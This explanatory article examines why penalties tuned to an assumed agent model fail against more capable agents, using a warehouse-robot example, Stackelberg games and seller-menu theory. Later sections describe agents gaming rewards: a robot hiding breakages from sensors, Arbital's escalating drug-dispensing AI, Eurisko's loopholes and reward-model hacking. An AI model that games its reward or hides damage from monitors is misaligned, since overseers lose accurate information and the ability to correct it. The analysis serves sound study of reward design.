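# Penalties tuned to one model of an agent, and why they fail against stronger or differently rational agents

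## What does a penalty design assume about the agent?

A penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from the reward of an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, when it does something unwanted. For example, a regulator might fine a factory for each tonne of pollution, or an engineer might train a robot by reinforcement learning and take points away for every collision. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward. Penalties change what the agent gains from each action but leave the choice to the agent. The designer therefore has to predict what the agent will choose, based on assumptions about what it can do, how far ahead it looks and how well it chooses. These assumptions make up the agent model.

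Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and game theorists treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a teacher who writes a grading policy. If only the final exam counts, students may skip the homework and cram the night before. Counting homework and attendance too gives them a reason to study regularly. To get the second policy right, the teacher must foresee how students will react to the first.

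### One optimization inside another

Let p be the size of the penalty per unit of damage. The agent has a set A of possible actions. Each action a brings it a reward R(a) and causes some measured damage M(a). The agent takes the action in A that makes

R(a) − p × M(a)

as large as possible. Such an action is a best response to p, written a*(p). The designer has a different score. Let V(a) be the true result of an action, with real damage counted at its real cost, and let c(p) be whatever the penalty itself costs the designer. The designer then looks for the p that makes

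V(a*(p)) − c(p)

as large as possible. This is a bilevel problem: to score any candidate p, the designer must first solve the agent's problem at that p. Measured and true damage have separate symbols because a penalty can attach only to what a sensor or an inspector records.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives a more general version, in which a leader steers several followers at once with payments instead of deductions. Each follower solves its own Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. Each also has its own discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The leader maximizes her own long-run value minus a weighted cost of the payments. The algorithm takes the followers' decision processes as inputs, so the leader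 needs a complete model of every follower before she can compute the payments. It also assumes that a follower with several equally good options picks the one the leader prefers.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries goods across a warehouse and can take a careful route, take a shortcut or stand idle. The careful route has a task value of 6 and breaks 0.2 items on average. The shortcut has a task value of 10 and breaks one item. Standing idle has a task value of 0 and breaks nothing. The designer receives the same task value as the robot but loses 20 for every broken item. She also loses 0.05 for each unit of the penalty p, perhaps because a larger penalty slows the robot's learning. The sensors record breakages correctly for these three actions.

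With penalty p, the robot's payoff is 6 − 0.2p on the careful route, 10 − p on the shortcut and 0 when idle. The careful route is at least as good for the robot as the shortcut when 6 − 0.2p ≥ 10 − p, or p ≥ 5, and at least as good as idling when 6 − 0.2p ≥ 0, or p ≤ 30. Within that range, the designer gets 6 − 20 × 0.2 − 0.05p = 2 − 0.05p.

| Penalty p | Robot's payoff: careful | Robot's payoff: shortcut | Robot's payoff: idle | Robot's choice | Designer's result |
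|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | shortcut | −10.00 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 6 | 0 | shortcut | −10.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | careful (tie) | 1.75 |
| 20 | 2 | −10 | 0 | careful | 1.00 |
| 40 | −2 | −30 | 0 | idle | −2.00 |

Since 2 − 0.05p falls as p grows, the designer wants the smallest penalty that still keeps the robot off the shortcut. The computed optimum is p = 5, which gives a value of 1.75.

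In the row for p = 20, the penalty equals the designer's loss from a broken item, so the robot's payoffs (2, −10 and 0) match her own values before the cost of the penalty is subtracted. She would hardly need to predict the robot, since whatever is best for it is best for her. The bilevel optimum sets the penalty at a quarter of that loss because the agent model implies that a quarter is enough. The smaller penalty saves her 0.75, but that saving depends on the model being accurate.

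### Why not an enormous penalty?

Too small a penalty lets the robot take the shortcut. Setting p at 1,000 prevents this, but in the warehouse the robot then stands still and the designer loses 50. Both kinds of loss also occur in real training.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained a program to cross a small grid to a goal without entering lava. At each step, there was a 25% chance that a random move replaced the chosen one. They varied the penalty for lava between 0 and −5, and found that small penalties produced unsafe behaviour and large ones lengthened training. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write that penalty factors often have to be large, and that without careful tuning they lead to either excessive caution or persistent violations.

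Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured how cautious a high penalty can make an agent. They trained a simulated vehicle to follow a weaving path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, while the permitted lane reaches only 1.8 metres, so the vehicle could not track the path perfectly and stay safe. With a low penalty, it stayed safe in 1.8% of test episodes and its typical sideways error was 0.53 metres. With a high penalty, it was safe in every episode, but the error rose to 1.11 metres. Their own method, which blocks unsafe control inputs outright, was also safe in every episode and had an error of 0.53 metres, so the high penalty had made the vehicle keep further from the edge than safety required.

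The contrast between the penalties was weaker in a second task, in which a quadrotor flew a vertical loop under a ceiling. The share of safe episodes rose from 47.3% to 99.9%, while the position error rose only from 1.00 to 1.14 metres, with overlapping confidence intervals. The method with hard limits again did much better, with an error of 0.59 metres. However, hard limits require a model of how the vehicle moves and a region of states that the engineer has certified as safe, while a penalty requires only one number.

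### Why designers model the agent at all

Trying out penalties one by one, instead of predicting their effects, scales badly as requirements are added, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues show in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time, with a separate penalty weight for each requirement. They tried seven values per weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for three million steps at every setting. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced the required behaviour, and many also let the agent do the main task well. With two requirements, 2 of 49 settings gave an agent that met both and still did the task well. With all three, none of the 343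 settings did. A finer grid might have found one, but it would have needed even more training runs.

Instead of using those runs, a designer can predict the agent's response by calculation. According to *Learning to Lead* (2025), a principal (the designer) can calculate the agent's best response to every scheme she might offer, and choose among the schemes accordingly, if she knows the agent's reward function and how likely each type of agent is, and can count on the agent to be rational.

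Another hope is for a formula that yields a penalty large enough to work whatever the agent is like. Researchers have proved several such thresholds, but properties of the agent keep turning up inside them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step. Safe actions beat unsafe ones if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max,

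where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, γ is the agent's discount factor, and H* bounds how many steps can pass before a doomed course of action ends in an unsafe state. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and H* = 10. An agent with γ = 0.99 needs C above about 0.11, and one with γ = 0.9 needs C above about 1.87.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a different threshold, for an AI agent that can consult a human at some cost. Every optimal joint policy is safe if the penalty exceeds (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η), where c_ask and c_over are the costs of asking and of oversight, and η is the smallest probability of a violation under any unsafe policy. If the costs sum to 1 and η = 0.1, the threshold is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.99. Patience raises the required penalty here because a patient agent adds up the costs of staying safe over a longer future. In the first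 setting, patience lowers the required penalty because a delayed penalty matters more to a patient agent. A designer who is unsure of γ therefore cannot say in general whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate it.

The threshold of Nangue Tasse and colleagues depends on the action set in the same way. It rises with the longest expected time that any policy (a rule for choosing actions in each state) takes to finish the task, and it falls as the smallest difference between any two policies in their chance of finishing safely grows. An agent with additional actions in the same environment has additional policies, which may increase the longest time or reduce the smallest difference but cannot do the opposite. The penalty needed to guarantee safety may therefore rise but cannot fall.

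### The three parts of the agent model

Wu and colleagues include an action space and a discount factor in the follower's decision problem, and select the follower's policy with an "arg max". These correspond to the three parts of the agent model (the action set, the planning horizon and the way of choosing), any of which can be wrong even if the others are right.

The designer's action set is wrong when it omits something the agent can do. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) retells a textbook case of a robot that earns reward for collecting rubbish and so makes more rubbish to collect. The designer's list included collecting rubbish but not dumping it. The list can also include an action the agent cannot take. If a fallen shelf blocks the careful route, the warehouse robot at p = 5 takes the shortcut, because its payoff is 5 for the shortcut and 0 for idling,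 and the designer is left with −10.25.

A design gets the planning horizon wrong if the agent counts consequences over a longer or shorter period than the designer assumed. In the warehouse as described, the robot makes one choice and is penalized immediately, so the horizon has no effect. If the breakages were discovered only in a monthly audit, the same p would have no effect on a robot that counts only today's reward.

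A penalty design is wrong about how the agent chooses when the agent takes the highest-paying action less reliably, or more reliably, than the design assumes. People make mistakes and follow habits, which economists often model with quantal response, where better-paying actions are more likely but not certain. Trained programs fall short for a different reason. Roy and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee finding the optimal policy, so a correctly specified reward can still produce the wrong behaviour. They say practitioners really need to know which reward would lead a particular training algorithm to a satisfactory policy. Devidze accounts for the algorithm by having the teacher choose a reward based on the learner's current policy, after which the learner updates with its own algorithm and the cycle repeats. Many rewards have the same optimal policy but differ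 greatly in how fast a learner reaches it.

All three parts also assume that the designer knows the agent's payoffs. An engineer who writes the robot's reward knows them. In the application Wu and colleagues have in mind, a network defender plants decoy machines to mislead an attacker and has to guess the attacker's payoffs.

### Two ways of being more capable

Calling an agent "stronger" can mean two things, and they have different consequences for a penalty design.

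An agent can get better at finding the best response without gaining new actions. If the designer assumed perfect choice, this improvement brings the agent closer to the prediction, and once it always finds the best response, more computing power changes nothing. The improvement does harm when the design relied on the agent choosing imperfectly. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps to the careful route unless another option's payoff is at least 1 higher. At p = 4 the shortcut's payoff is only 0.8 higher, so the robot stays careful and the designer gets 1.80, slightly better than the 1.75 computed for a perfect chooser. If an upgrade then lets the robot act on small differences, it switches to the shortcut, and the designer's result drops to −10.20 with the same actions available to the robot.

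An agent can also be more capable because it has more actions, and in that case choosing perfectly does not by itself protect the designer. Adding actions cannot lower the agent's best payoff, because every old action is still available, but it can make the designer's result worse. At p = 5, the robot drops the careful route for any new action that gives it a payoff above 5 after the penalty, whatever that action does to the designer's true result. At p = 20, with accurate sensors, the robot's payoff equals the designer's value, not counting any loss from the penalty itself, so any new action the robot prefers to the careful route must also be better for the designer. This is no longer guaranteed if the sensors miss some of the damage.

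## Why can a small error in the agent model ruin the computed optimum?

At a penalty of 5, the warehouse robot earns 5 on either the careful route or the shortcut, so the designer's payoff depends on how it breaks the tie. She gets the 1.75 she computed if it takes the careful route, but 10 − 20 − 0.25 = −10.25 if it takes the shortcut.

The tie arises because the designer wants the smallest penalty that works. If the robot still strictly preferred the careful route, she could lower the penalty. So whenever a larger penalty makes her worse off and the agent would misbehave without one, her optimum leaves the agent indifferent between the action she wants and the agent's best alternative. Madarász and Prat (2010) point out in *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* that a profit-maximizing seller likewise leaves the buyer of each product indifferent between that product and some other option,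 which may be buying nothing. If the buyer strictly preferred the product, the seller could charge more.

Suppose the designer has everything right except that the training software registers her penalty 2% too weakly, as 4.9. The robot's payoffs become 5.02 on the careful route and 5.10 on the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut. The designer gets −10.25, which is 12 less than she expected. An equally small error in the other direction, to 5.1, would have been harmless because the robot would have stayed on the careful route.

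### Why the designer's result jumps

| Penalty p | Robot's payoff: careful | Robot's payoff: shortcut | Robot's best payoff | Designer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 5.02 | 5.10 | 5.10 | −10.245 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.75 or −10.25 |
| 5.1 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 4.98 | 1.745 |

The robot's best payoff falls gradually as the penalty passes 5, because both routes give it the same payoff at the point where it switches. The designer's values for the two routes differ by 12 at that point, so her result jumps by that amount.

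The shortcut brings 4 more in task value and breaks 0.8 more items. At p = 5, the extra penalty of 5 × 0.8 = 4 cancels the robot's gain, leaving a tie. The designer also gains the 4, but the extra breakages cost her 20 × 0.8 = 16, so the jump is 12, or (20 − 5) × 0.8. With accurate sensors, the jump at any tie is the designer's real loss per broken item minus the penalty, multiplied by the extra breakages. A low penalty therefore saves the designer money but makes the jump larger. If the robot happened to switch at p = 20, there would be no jump.

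When the designer acts through an agent, misjudging the agent's payoffs by 0.1 can leave her 12 worse off. If she could order the robot onto a route directly, misjudging the value of each route by at most 0.1 would lead her to a route at most 0.2 less valuable than the best one. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in leader-follower games generally. If the follower's payoffs change slightly, or its response is slightly suboptimal, it can end up choosing an action that is much worse for the leader.

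The jump depends on the agent having separate options. A factory that can choose any level of output will usually cut its pollution a little when the fine rises a little, so a regulator who slightly misjudges the factory's costs gets slightly more pollution than she predicted.

### Optimistic and pessimistic values

To describe what a tie does to the designer, Wu and colleagues give each design two values. Let BR(p) be the set of all the agent's best responses to p. The optimistic value of p assumes that the agent picks the one the designer likes best, and the pessimistic value assumes that it picks the one she likes least:

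optimistic value of p = max over a in BR(p) of V(a) − c(p)

pessimistic value of p = min over a in BR(p) of V(a) − c(p)

At p = 5, these are 1.75 and −10.25. If the agent has only one best response, they are equal.

A designer who chooses p to maximize the optimistic value is looking for a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Maximizing the pessimistic value leads to a weak one. Gan and colleagues call the strong version the standard solution for such games, so a designer who uses a standard algorithm has usually assumed that the agent breaks ties in her favor. Wei, Han and Fu state this assumption explicitly for their payment algorithm.

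The pessimistic problem can lack a solution, as it does in the warehouse example. A penalty of 5.1 guarantees the designer 1.745, and 5.01 guarantees 1.7495. Her guarantee approaches 1.75 as the penalty falls toward 5, but at exactly 5 it drops to −10.25. No penalty is best, so there is no weak Stackelberg equilibrium. This does little practical harm, since she can use 5.01 and give up 0.0005. Game theorists have long recommended nudging the design in this way, which removes the tie, but a penalty of 5.01 still leaves almost no room for misjudging the robot's payoffs.

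Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, think a leader with a single follower can reasonably assume that he will break ties in her favour, since he gets the same payoff either way. With several followers, they think this assumption is wishful. The followers then settle into an equilibrium, a set of choices from which none of them gains by deviating alone, and there may be many equilibria. The one the leader likes best can leave every follower worse off than another would, so she has little reason to expect it.

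The argument about favours is fairly convincing for an employee who likes his boss. A trained robot has no such goodwill, and which of two equally rewarded routes it learns may depend on its starting parameters or on which route it tried first. The argument also applies only to exact ties. If the designer has misjudged the payoffs, the agent isn't indifferent, and it would get a lower payoff by doing her a favour.

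### Two grids

Wu and colleagues built a small example in which the design cannot be nudged. A follower starts at cell (1,2) of a 4-by-4 grid with some obstacles. He can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and he does not discount later rewards. He gets a reward of 3 for reaching cell (4,1) or 2 for reaching cell (4,3), and he cannot leave either cell. The leader may place up to 1 unit of extra reward on cell (3,3), which lies on the way to (4,3). She gets 1 if the follower passes through (3,3) and nothing otherwise. She is like a network defender who wants an intruder to visit a decoy.

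If she places x on the decoy cell, the follower gets 2 + x from the path through it and 3 from the path to (4,1). With any x below 1, he goes to (4,1) and she gets 0. With x = 1, he gets 3 from either path. If he breaks the tie in her favour, she gets 1, so the best optimistic value is 1. If he breaks it against her, she gets 0, as she does with every smaller x, so the best pessimistic value is 0. She would need to place slightly more than 1 to make the decoy path strictly better for him, but her budget is 1.

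The second grid has one fewer obstacle, which opens two more paths. Path 3 passes through the decoy and ends at (4,3), like Path 1. Path 4 ends at (4,1) without passing the decoy, like Path 2. Paths 1 and 3 give the follower the same payoff whatever the leader does, and so do Paths 2 and 4. One of these pairs is always best, so the follower never has a single best response, however the leader allocates reward.

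That defeats the advice to nudge the design until the best response is unique, but the leader doesn't need a unique best response. A tie hurts her only if it includes a response that is bad for her. If her budget were 1.5 and she placed 1.2 on the decoy, Paths 1 and 3 would each give the follower 3.2, and the other two would each give him 3. He would still have a tie to break, but she would get 1 either way.

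### A seller whose model is almost right

A better model of the agent does not necessarily shrink the loss in proportion, as Madarász and Prat (2017) prove in *Sellers with misspecified models*. They study a seller who offers a menu of products at fixed prices to a buyer whose tastes she knows only approximately. In the 2010 version of the paper, she works with a finite list of typical buyers, while real buyers vary continuously. She also knows an upper limit on the distance between any real buyer and the typical buyer who represents him.

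Their proof uses an example, shown here with numbers filled in. Buyers have types t spread evenly between 0 and 2. A generic product is worth 10 to everyone. The seller can also offer personalized products y between 1 and 2, and product y is worth 10 + 4 × (t − 1 − 2|y − t|) to buyer t, so a buyer with t above 1 likes product y = t best. Production is free. A seller with the true model sells the generic product at 10 to every buyer with t below 1, and sells each buyer with t above 1 product y = t at 10 + 4 × (t − 1). Her average profit per buyer is 11.

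Now suppose her model contains only types in steps of 0.01. Her computed menu has the generic product at 10, product 1.50 at 12, product 1.51 at 12.04, and so on. Each buyer in the model is indifferent between his own product and the generic one. But a real buyer with t = 1.504 values product 1.50 at 11.984, which is 0.016 less than its price, and product 1.51 suits him even less. He buys the generic product. So does every other buyer whose type falls between two steps, and the seller's average profit is 10.

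A finer model does not help. With steps of 0.0001, the buyer's shortfall is much smaller but not zero, so he still buys the generic product at 10. The seller's profit stays at 10 for any step size above zero.

The loss persists because the buyer's alternative is much less profitable for the seller. If he had been choosing between product 1.50 and product 1.49, his switch would have cost the seller only 0.04, and less still if the products were closer together. Economists say that a local constraint binds when an agent is indifferent between neighbouring options, and that a non-local constraint binds when the options are far apart. The warehouse robot faces a binding non-local constraint because there is no intermediate route between the careful one and the shortcut.

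### Sharing the profit

Madarász and Prat suggest a correction. The seller first computes the best menu as if her model were true. She then keeps the same products but cuts each price by a fixed share s of the profit she would make on that product. More profitable products get larger discounts, so a buyer who was indifferent between two products now prefers the more profitable one.

In the example, a share of 1% lowers the price of product 1.50 from 12 to 11.88 and the generic price from 10 to 9.90. The buyer with t = 1.504 gains 0.104 from product 1.50 and 0.10 from the generic one, so he buys product 1.50. Some buyers just above t = 1 still choose the generic product, but the average profit recovers to about 10.7. A flat discount would not have helped, because taking the same amount off every price doesn't change which product the buyer prefers.

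The general guarantee comes from weighing two losses. We scale the problem so that the largest possible profit and the largest distance between two buyer types are both 1. K is the fastest rate at which a product's value changes with the buyer's type, and ε is the largest distance between a real buyer and his typical buyer.

1. A real buyer and his typical buyer can disagree about how much better one product is than another by at most 2Kε.
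2. If the real buyer takes a different product from the one meant for his typical buyer, its discount can therefore be at most 2Kε smaller. Since the discount is s times the profit, its profit can be at most 2Kε/s lower.
3. The discounts themselves cost the seller at most s.

The sum s + 2Kε/s has its minimum, 2√(2Kε), at s = √(2Kε). Madarász and Prat apply this argument twice, once from the model to the truth and once from the truth to the model, and conclude that the seller's total loss is at most 4√(2Kε). This bound shrinks to zero as the model improves.

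The bound on the loss shrinks slowly as ε falls, however. With K = 1 and ε = 0.005, the formula gives a share of 10% and guarantees only that the loss stays below 40% of the largest possible profit. Reducing that bound to 4% requires an ε a hundred times smaller. In the example with steps of 0.01, the formula gives a share of about 9%, which leaves the seller with roughly 10, no better than the uncorrected menu. With steps of 0.0001, it gives about 0.9%, and her profit is about 10.9. The formula has to cover every problem with the same K and ε, so a smaller share may do better in a particular problem, but the seller would need to know more about her buyers to choose it.

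Madarász and Prat also prove that no scheme of this two-step kind gives such a guarantee without some form of profit sharing. Their proof uses a single constructed family of problems, but they argue that many others would work, because binding non-local constraints are very common once buyers differ in more than one respect. The theorem doesn't cover schemes that start from something other than the model's optimal menu.

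The same correction works in the warehouse. Suppose the designer adds 1% of her own result to the robot's payoff at p = 5. The careful route then gives the robot 5 + 0.0175 and the shortcut gives it 5 − 0.1025, so it prefers the careful route by 0.12. Apart from scale and a small constant, these are the payoffs it would have under a penalty of about 5.15, so sharing the result has the effect of moving the penalty slightly towards 20, where the robot's interests match the designer's. Economists call a fixed share of the outcome a linear contract, and they also study it as a defence against unknown actions. Like a penalty of 20, a linear contract protects the designer only if her sensors record all the damage.

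### When the optimum is safe

The problem disappears when the leader's optimum lies strictly inside the region where the response she wants is best for the follower. In the first grid, a budget above 1 is enough, because any x greater than 1 makes the decoy path strictly better and the leader still gets her full payoff of 1. Wu and colleagues prove a general version for leaders who are rewarded exactly when the follower reaches a cell where they can place reward. Such a leader has an optimal allocation inside the region if and only if she can reach her best optimistic value without using her whole budget. If she can't, no allocation guarantees her that value however the follower breaks ties.

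The warehouse fails this test because the penalty itself lowers the designer's result. If it didn't, every penalty from 5 to 30 would give her the same result of 2 (at the two ends, only if ties went her way), and she could choose one far from both ends. But each unit of penalty lowers her result by 0.05, so she has to decide how much of that result to give up for a margin above 5.

Even when a safe optimum exists, a standard solver may return an unsafe one. Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated network in which an attacker looks for a real target and a defender can spend up to 4 units making two decoys attractive. A standard solver put 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other, for a computed payoff of 0.655. They then let the attacker choose whichever response was worst for the defender, as long as it lowered his own payoff by no more than a millionth of a unit. Her payoff fell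 to 0.248. Placing 2.667 and 1.333 on the decoys had the same computed payoff and kept it under this test. The defender's payoff didn't depend on how much she spent, so nothing in the solver's objective favored one allocation over the other.

The damage varied between problems. On a 6-by-6 grid, the solver's design had a computed payoff of 0.433, but the payoff fell to 0.396 when the attacker could give up a millionth and to 0.107 when he could give up a thousandth. On a 10-by-10 grid, the payoff fell only from 0.495 to 0.491 when he could give up a thousandth. A designer can't tell from the computed optimum alone which case she is in.

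Spare budget also doesn't help if the designer cannot reward the behavior she cares about. In another of Wu and colleagues' grids, the leader wants the follower to pass through cell (3,3) but can place reward only at cell (4,2). Two paths lead to (4,2), and only one goes through (3,3). Any positive reward, however large, makes both paths equally attractive, so the leader gets 1 or 0 depending on which one the follower takes. A warehouse designer would be in the same position if the robot had two careful routes with equal task values and equal recorded breakages, and one of them also damaged the floor. No value of p would steer the robot away from that route, because the sensors do not record the damage.

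## What happens when the agent finds an action the designer did not list?

The warehouse designer chose p = 5 by comparing the careful route, the shortcut and standing idle. A robot with a better planner, a new gripper or more practice may have a fourth option that she never considered. Whether the robot uses that option depends only on what it would gain.

### When does the agent take a new action?

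Let b be an action outside the listed set. The agent prefers b to everything on the list when

R(b) − p × M(b) > max over listed a of R(a) − p × M(a)

In the warehouse at p = 5, the right-hand side is 5. The condition does not include V(b), the designer's own result, so it does not limit how bad b can be for her.

This is true even if the sensors record every breakage. Suppose the robot learns to stack a double load and rush it down the shortcut, for a task value of 20 and 2.5 broken items. At p = 5 its payoff is 20 − 12.5 = 7.5, so it abandons the careful route. The designer gets 20 − 50 − 0.25 = −30.25, which is three times worse than the shortcut she was trying to prevent. The robot loses only 5 for each broken item while the designer loses 20, so it will break many items if the reward is large enough. At p = 20 the double load would give the robot −30, and it would stay on the careful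 route.

### A robot that hides what it breaks

A penalty of 20 doesn't help if the new action also evades the sensors. Suppose the robot can take the shortcut and push the broken item under a shelf, where no sensor registers it. Hiding the item lowers the robot's payoff by h, perhaps because its reward function subtracts energy use, but doesn't lower the designer's. The robot's payoff from hiding is 10 − h whatever p is. The designer still loses the item, so she gets −10 − 0.05p.

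The careful route gives the robot at least as much reward as hiding when 6 − 0.2p ≥ 10 − h, which means p ≤ 5 × (h − 4). But p must still be at least 5 to keep the robot from using the shortcut openly. With h = 5.5, the design therefore works for p from 5 to 7.5 and fails above that.

| Penalty p | Robot's payoff: careful | Robot's payoff: shortcut | Robot's payoff: hide | Robot's choice | Recorded breakages | Designer's result |
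|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 6 | 4.5 | shortcut | 1 | −10.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | careful (tie) | 0.2 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.5 | careful | 0.2 | 1.70 |
| 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | careful (tie) | 0.2 | 1.625 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 2 | 4.5 | hide | 0 | −10.40 |
| 20 | 2 | −10 | 4.5 | hide | 0 | −11.00 |

Raising the penalty p from 7.5 to 8 causes the failure. Even a careful robot occasionally breaks something, so each extra unit of penalty lowers the expected payoff of being careful by 0.2 but doesn't change the payoff of hiding. The robot will give up as much as 4 + 0.2p to avoid detection, which increases with the penalty. A designer who raised p well above 5 to avoid the tie would therefore have caused the failure herself. She might not notice, because recorded breakages drop to zero when the robot starts hiding them.

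The range of penalties that work also shrinks as the robot gets better at hiding, from 5 to 10 at h = 6 to between 5 and 6 at h = 5.2. At h = 5 only p = 5 is left, where all three options tie, and below h = 5 no penalty works. At h = 4.5, for example, hiding yields 5.5. The careful route yields at least 5.5 only if p is 2.5 or less, but at those penalties the open shortcut yields at least 7.5. The designer then does best by setting no penalty and accepting a result of −10, because a positive penalty would only make her result worse.

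Economists who study law enforcement have found the same pattern when people can spend money or effort to avoid getting caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that because avoidance is costly, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, showed that heavier punishment or stricter enforcement does not necessarily deter crime and can backfire. In a model of price-fixing cartels by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), a higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge its customers by more, but only where a leniency programme reduces fines for members who report their cartel. These results are theoretical, so they show that such effects can happen but not how often they do.

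The designer's options depend on where the flaw is. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals, which call for a change to the reward, from environments with glitches or omissions, which usually call for a change to the environment, though the boundary is fuzzy. Hiding at h = 4.5 is mostly a problem with the environment. Boarding up the gap under the shelves might raise h to 8, and every penalty from 5 to 20 would then work. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses a formal model to derive a related rule that whoever gives an agent more tools should also widen the evaluation to cover what those tools can affect, or accept a higher risk. In the warehouse, a new gripper should therefore come with a new check on where things end up.

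### The nearest unblocked strategy

A designer who discovers the hiding trick could add a penalty for pushing things under shelves. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, she should expect the robot's next-best option to be a very similar action the penalty doesn't cover.

The article illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. With more computing power it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 from its score for doing so. It turns to cocaine, and they penalize a list of known drugs. It looks for a new, unlisted drug, and they penalize forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug. It then plans to build a separate machine to give people drugs, to pay humans to do it, and to advertise voluntary heroin use. After each patch its behaviour looks fine until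 it gets smarter and new options open up. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce opiates.

One of the argument's three premises is that the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search with the same effect. If an action scored well because it led to the goal, a similar action probably leads to the goal too. In the warehouse, the shortcut scores well because it is fast, and an agent that hides the shortcut is just as fast and avoids the penalty.

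Another premise is that the domain is too rich for anyone to list every relevant neighbour of the banned action. Arbital's counterexample is tic-tac-toe, where a programmer who penalizes playing in the centre can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. Nobody can check every chemical or scheme this way.

The remaining premise is that the designers can't state exactly what they want. This is false for chess, which is too complicated for a programmer to list the good moves, but she can define checkmate exactly, so a program that wins in an unexpected way still does what she wanted. The premise would also be false in the warehouse if the sensors caught all damage and p were 20.

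If all three hold, then each time the agent's options grow, it may find a new action that avoids every existing penalty. Arbital concludes that an AI should choose from a list of approved strategies rather than from every conceivable strategy that isn't banned.

The agent takes the unblocked action with the highest payoff, which is not necessarily the one "nearest" to the banned action. It will resemble the banned action only if similar actions have similar payoffs. That is often true, but the designer has the same problem if the replacement is completely different. The new action must also have a higher payoff than the acceptable one, so each patch that raises the cost of evasion helps. In the warehouse, it is enough to raise the lowest cost of evasion above 4 + 0.2p.

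Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko played a naval wargame whose rules required part of each fleet to stay out of battle as fuel tenders. It used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organizers changed the rules to slow the swap, but Lenat wrote that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, such as having a damaged ship sink itself so it would not slow the fleet.

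### Can the agent learn the rule behind the patches?

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. When the programmers forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and after each further ban it breaks a vase of another color, first red, then mauve-turquoise, then black. Armstrong proposes treating these bans, or patches, as examples from which the robot would learn what they have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. Even one patch requires some learning of this kind, since the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and any light.

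In the harder version, the designer gives the AI patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey a drunk person's orders", and hopes it will infer from them that it shouldn't imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether enough patches could achieve this, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

A commenter on the post was optimistic because neural networks tend to find simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this tendency fails badly when the simple pattern is the wrong one. If people press a button to give the AI reward, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest explanation of everything it has seen. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post, but did not say which parts he disagreed with.

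A different commenter thought the vase story was unrealistic, because a grandfather who shouts at a child for breaking a white vase never risks teaching the child that breaking blue ones is fine. This commenter wrote that the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write a "semi-general patch". The reply was that the one-line patches were only meant to illustrate the point.

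That commenter is right about vases, but generality alone is not enough. The warehouse penalty already covers every broken item on any route, and the hiding robot still avoids it. Language-model training also gives some reason for doubt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on the bad behaviours already discovered did not prevent further hacking.

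In a comment on the Arbital article, someone called Paul raised a different objection. He thought people were unlikely to build an advanced AI that maximizes something subject to ad hoc penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He expected sensible people to work on systems that don't maximize an explicit goal, such as agents that do what an overseer would approve of. Someone replied that these agents would probably also end up maximizing something over a rich space. Neither of them defended the penalties, though engineers still use such penalties to train robots and vehicles.

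### When can a proxy and the true goal disagree?

Arbital's argument is informal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved theorems about the closely related question of when an agent can improve its score on a proxy reward while doing worse on the true one. In the warehouse, the robot's payoff after the penalty is the proxy, and the designer's value is the true reward.

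Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that a policy π earns under the two rewards. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. This is uninteresting when the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or when one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

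In the warehouse at p = 15, with accurate sensors and no hiding, the cost of the penalty is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect how the designer ranks them.

| Policy | Robot's payoff at p = 15 | Designer's value before penalty cost |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 3 | 2 |
| idle | 0 | 0 |
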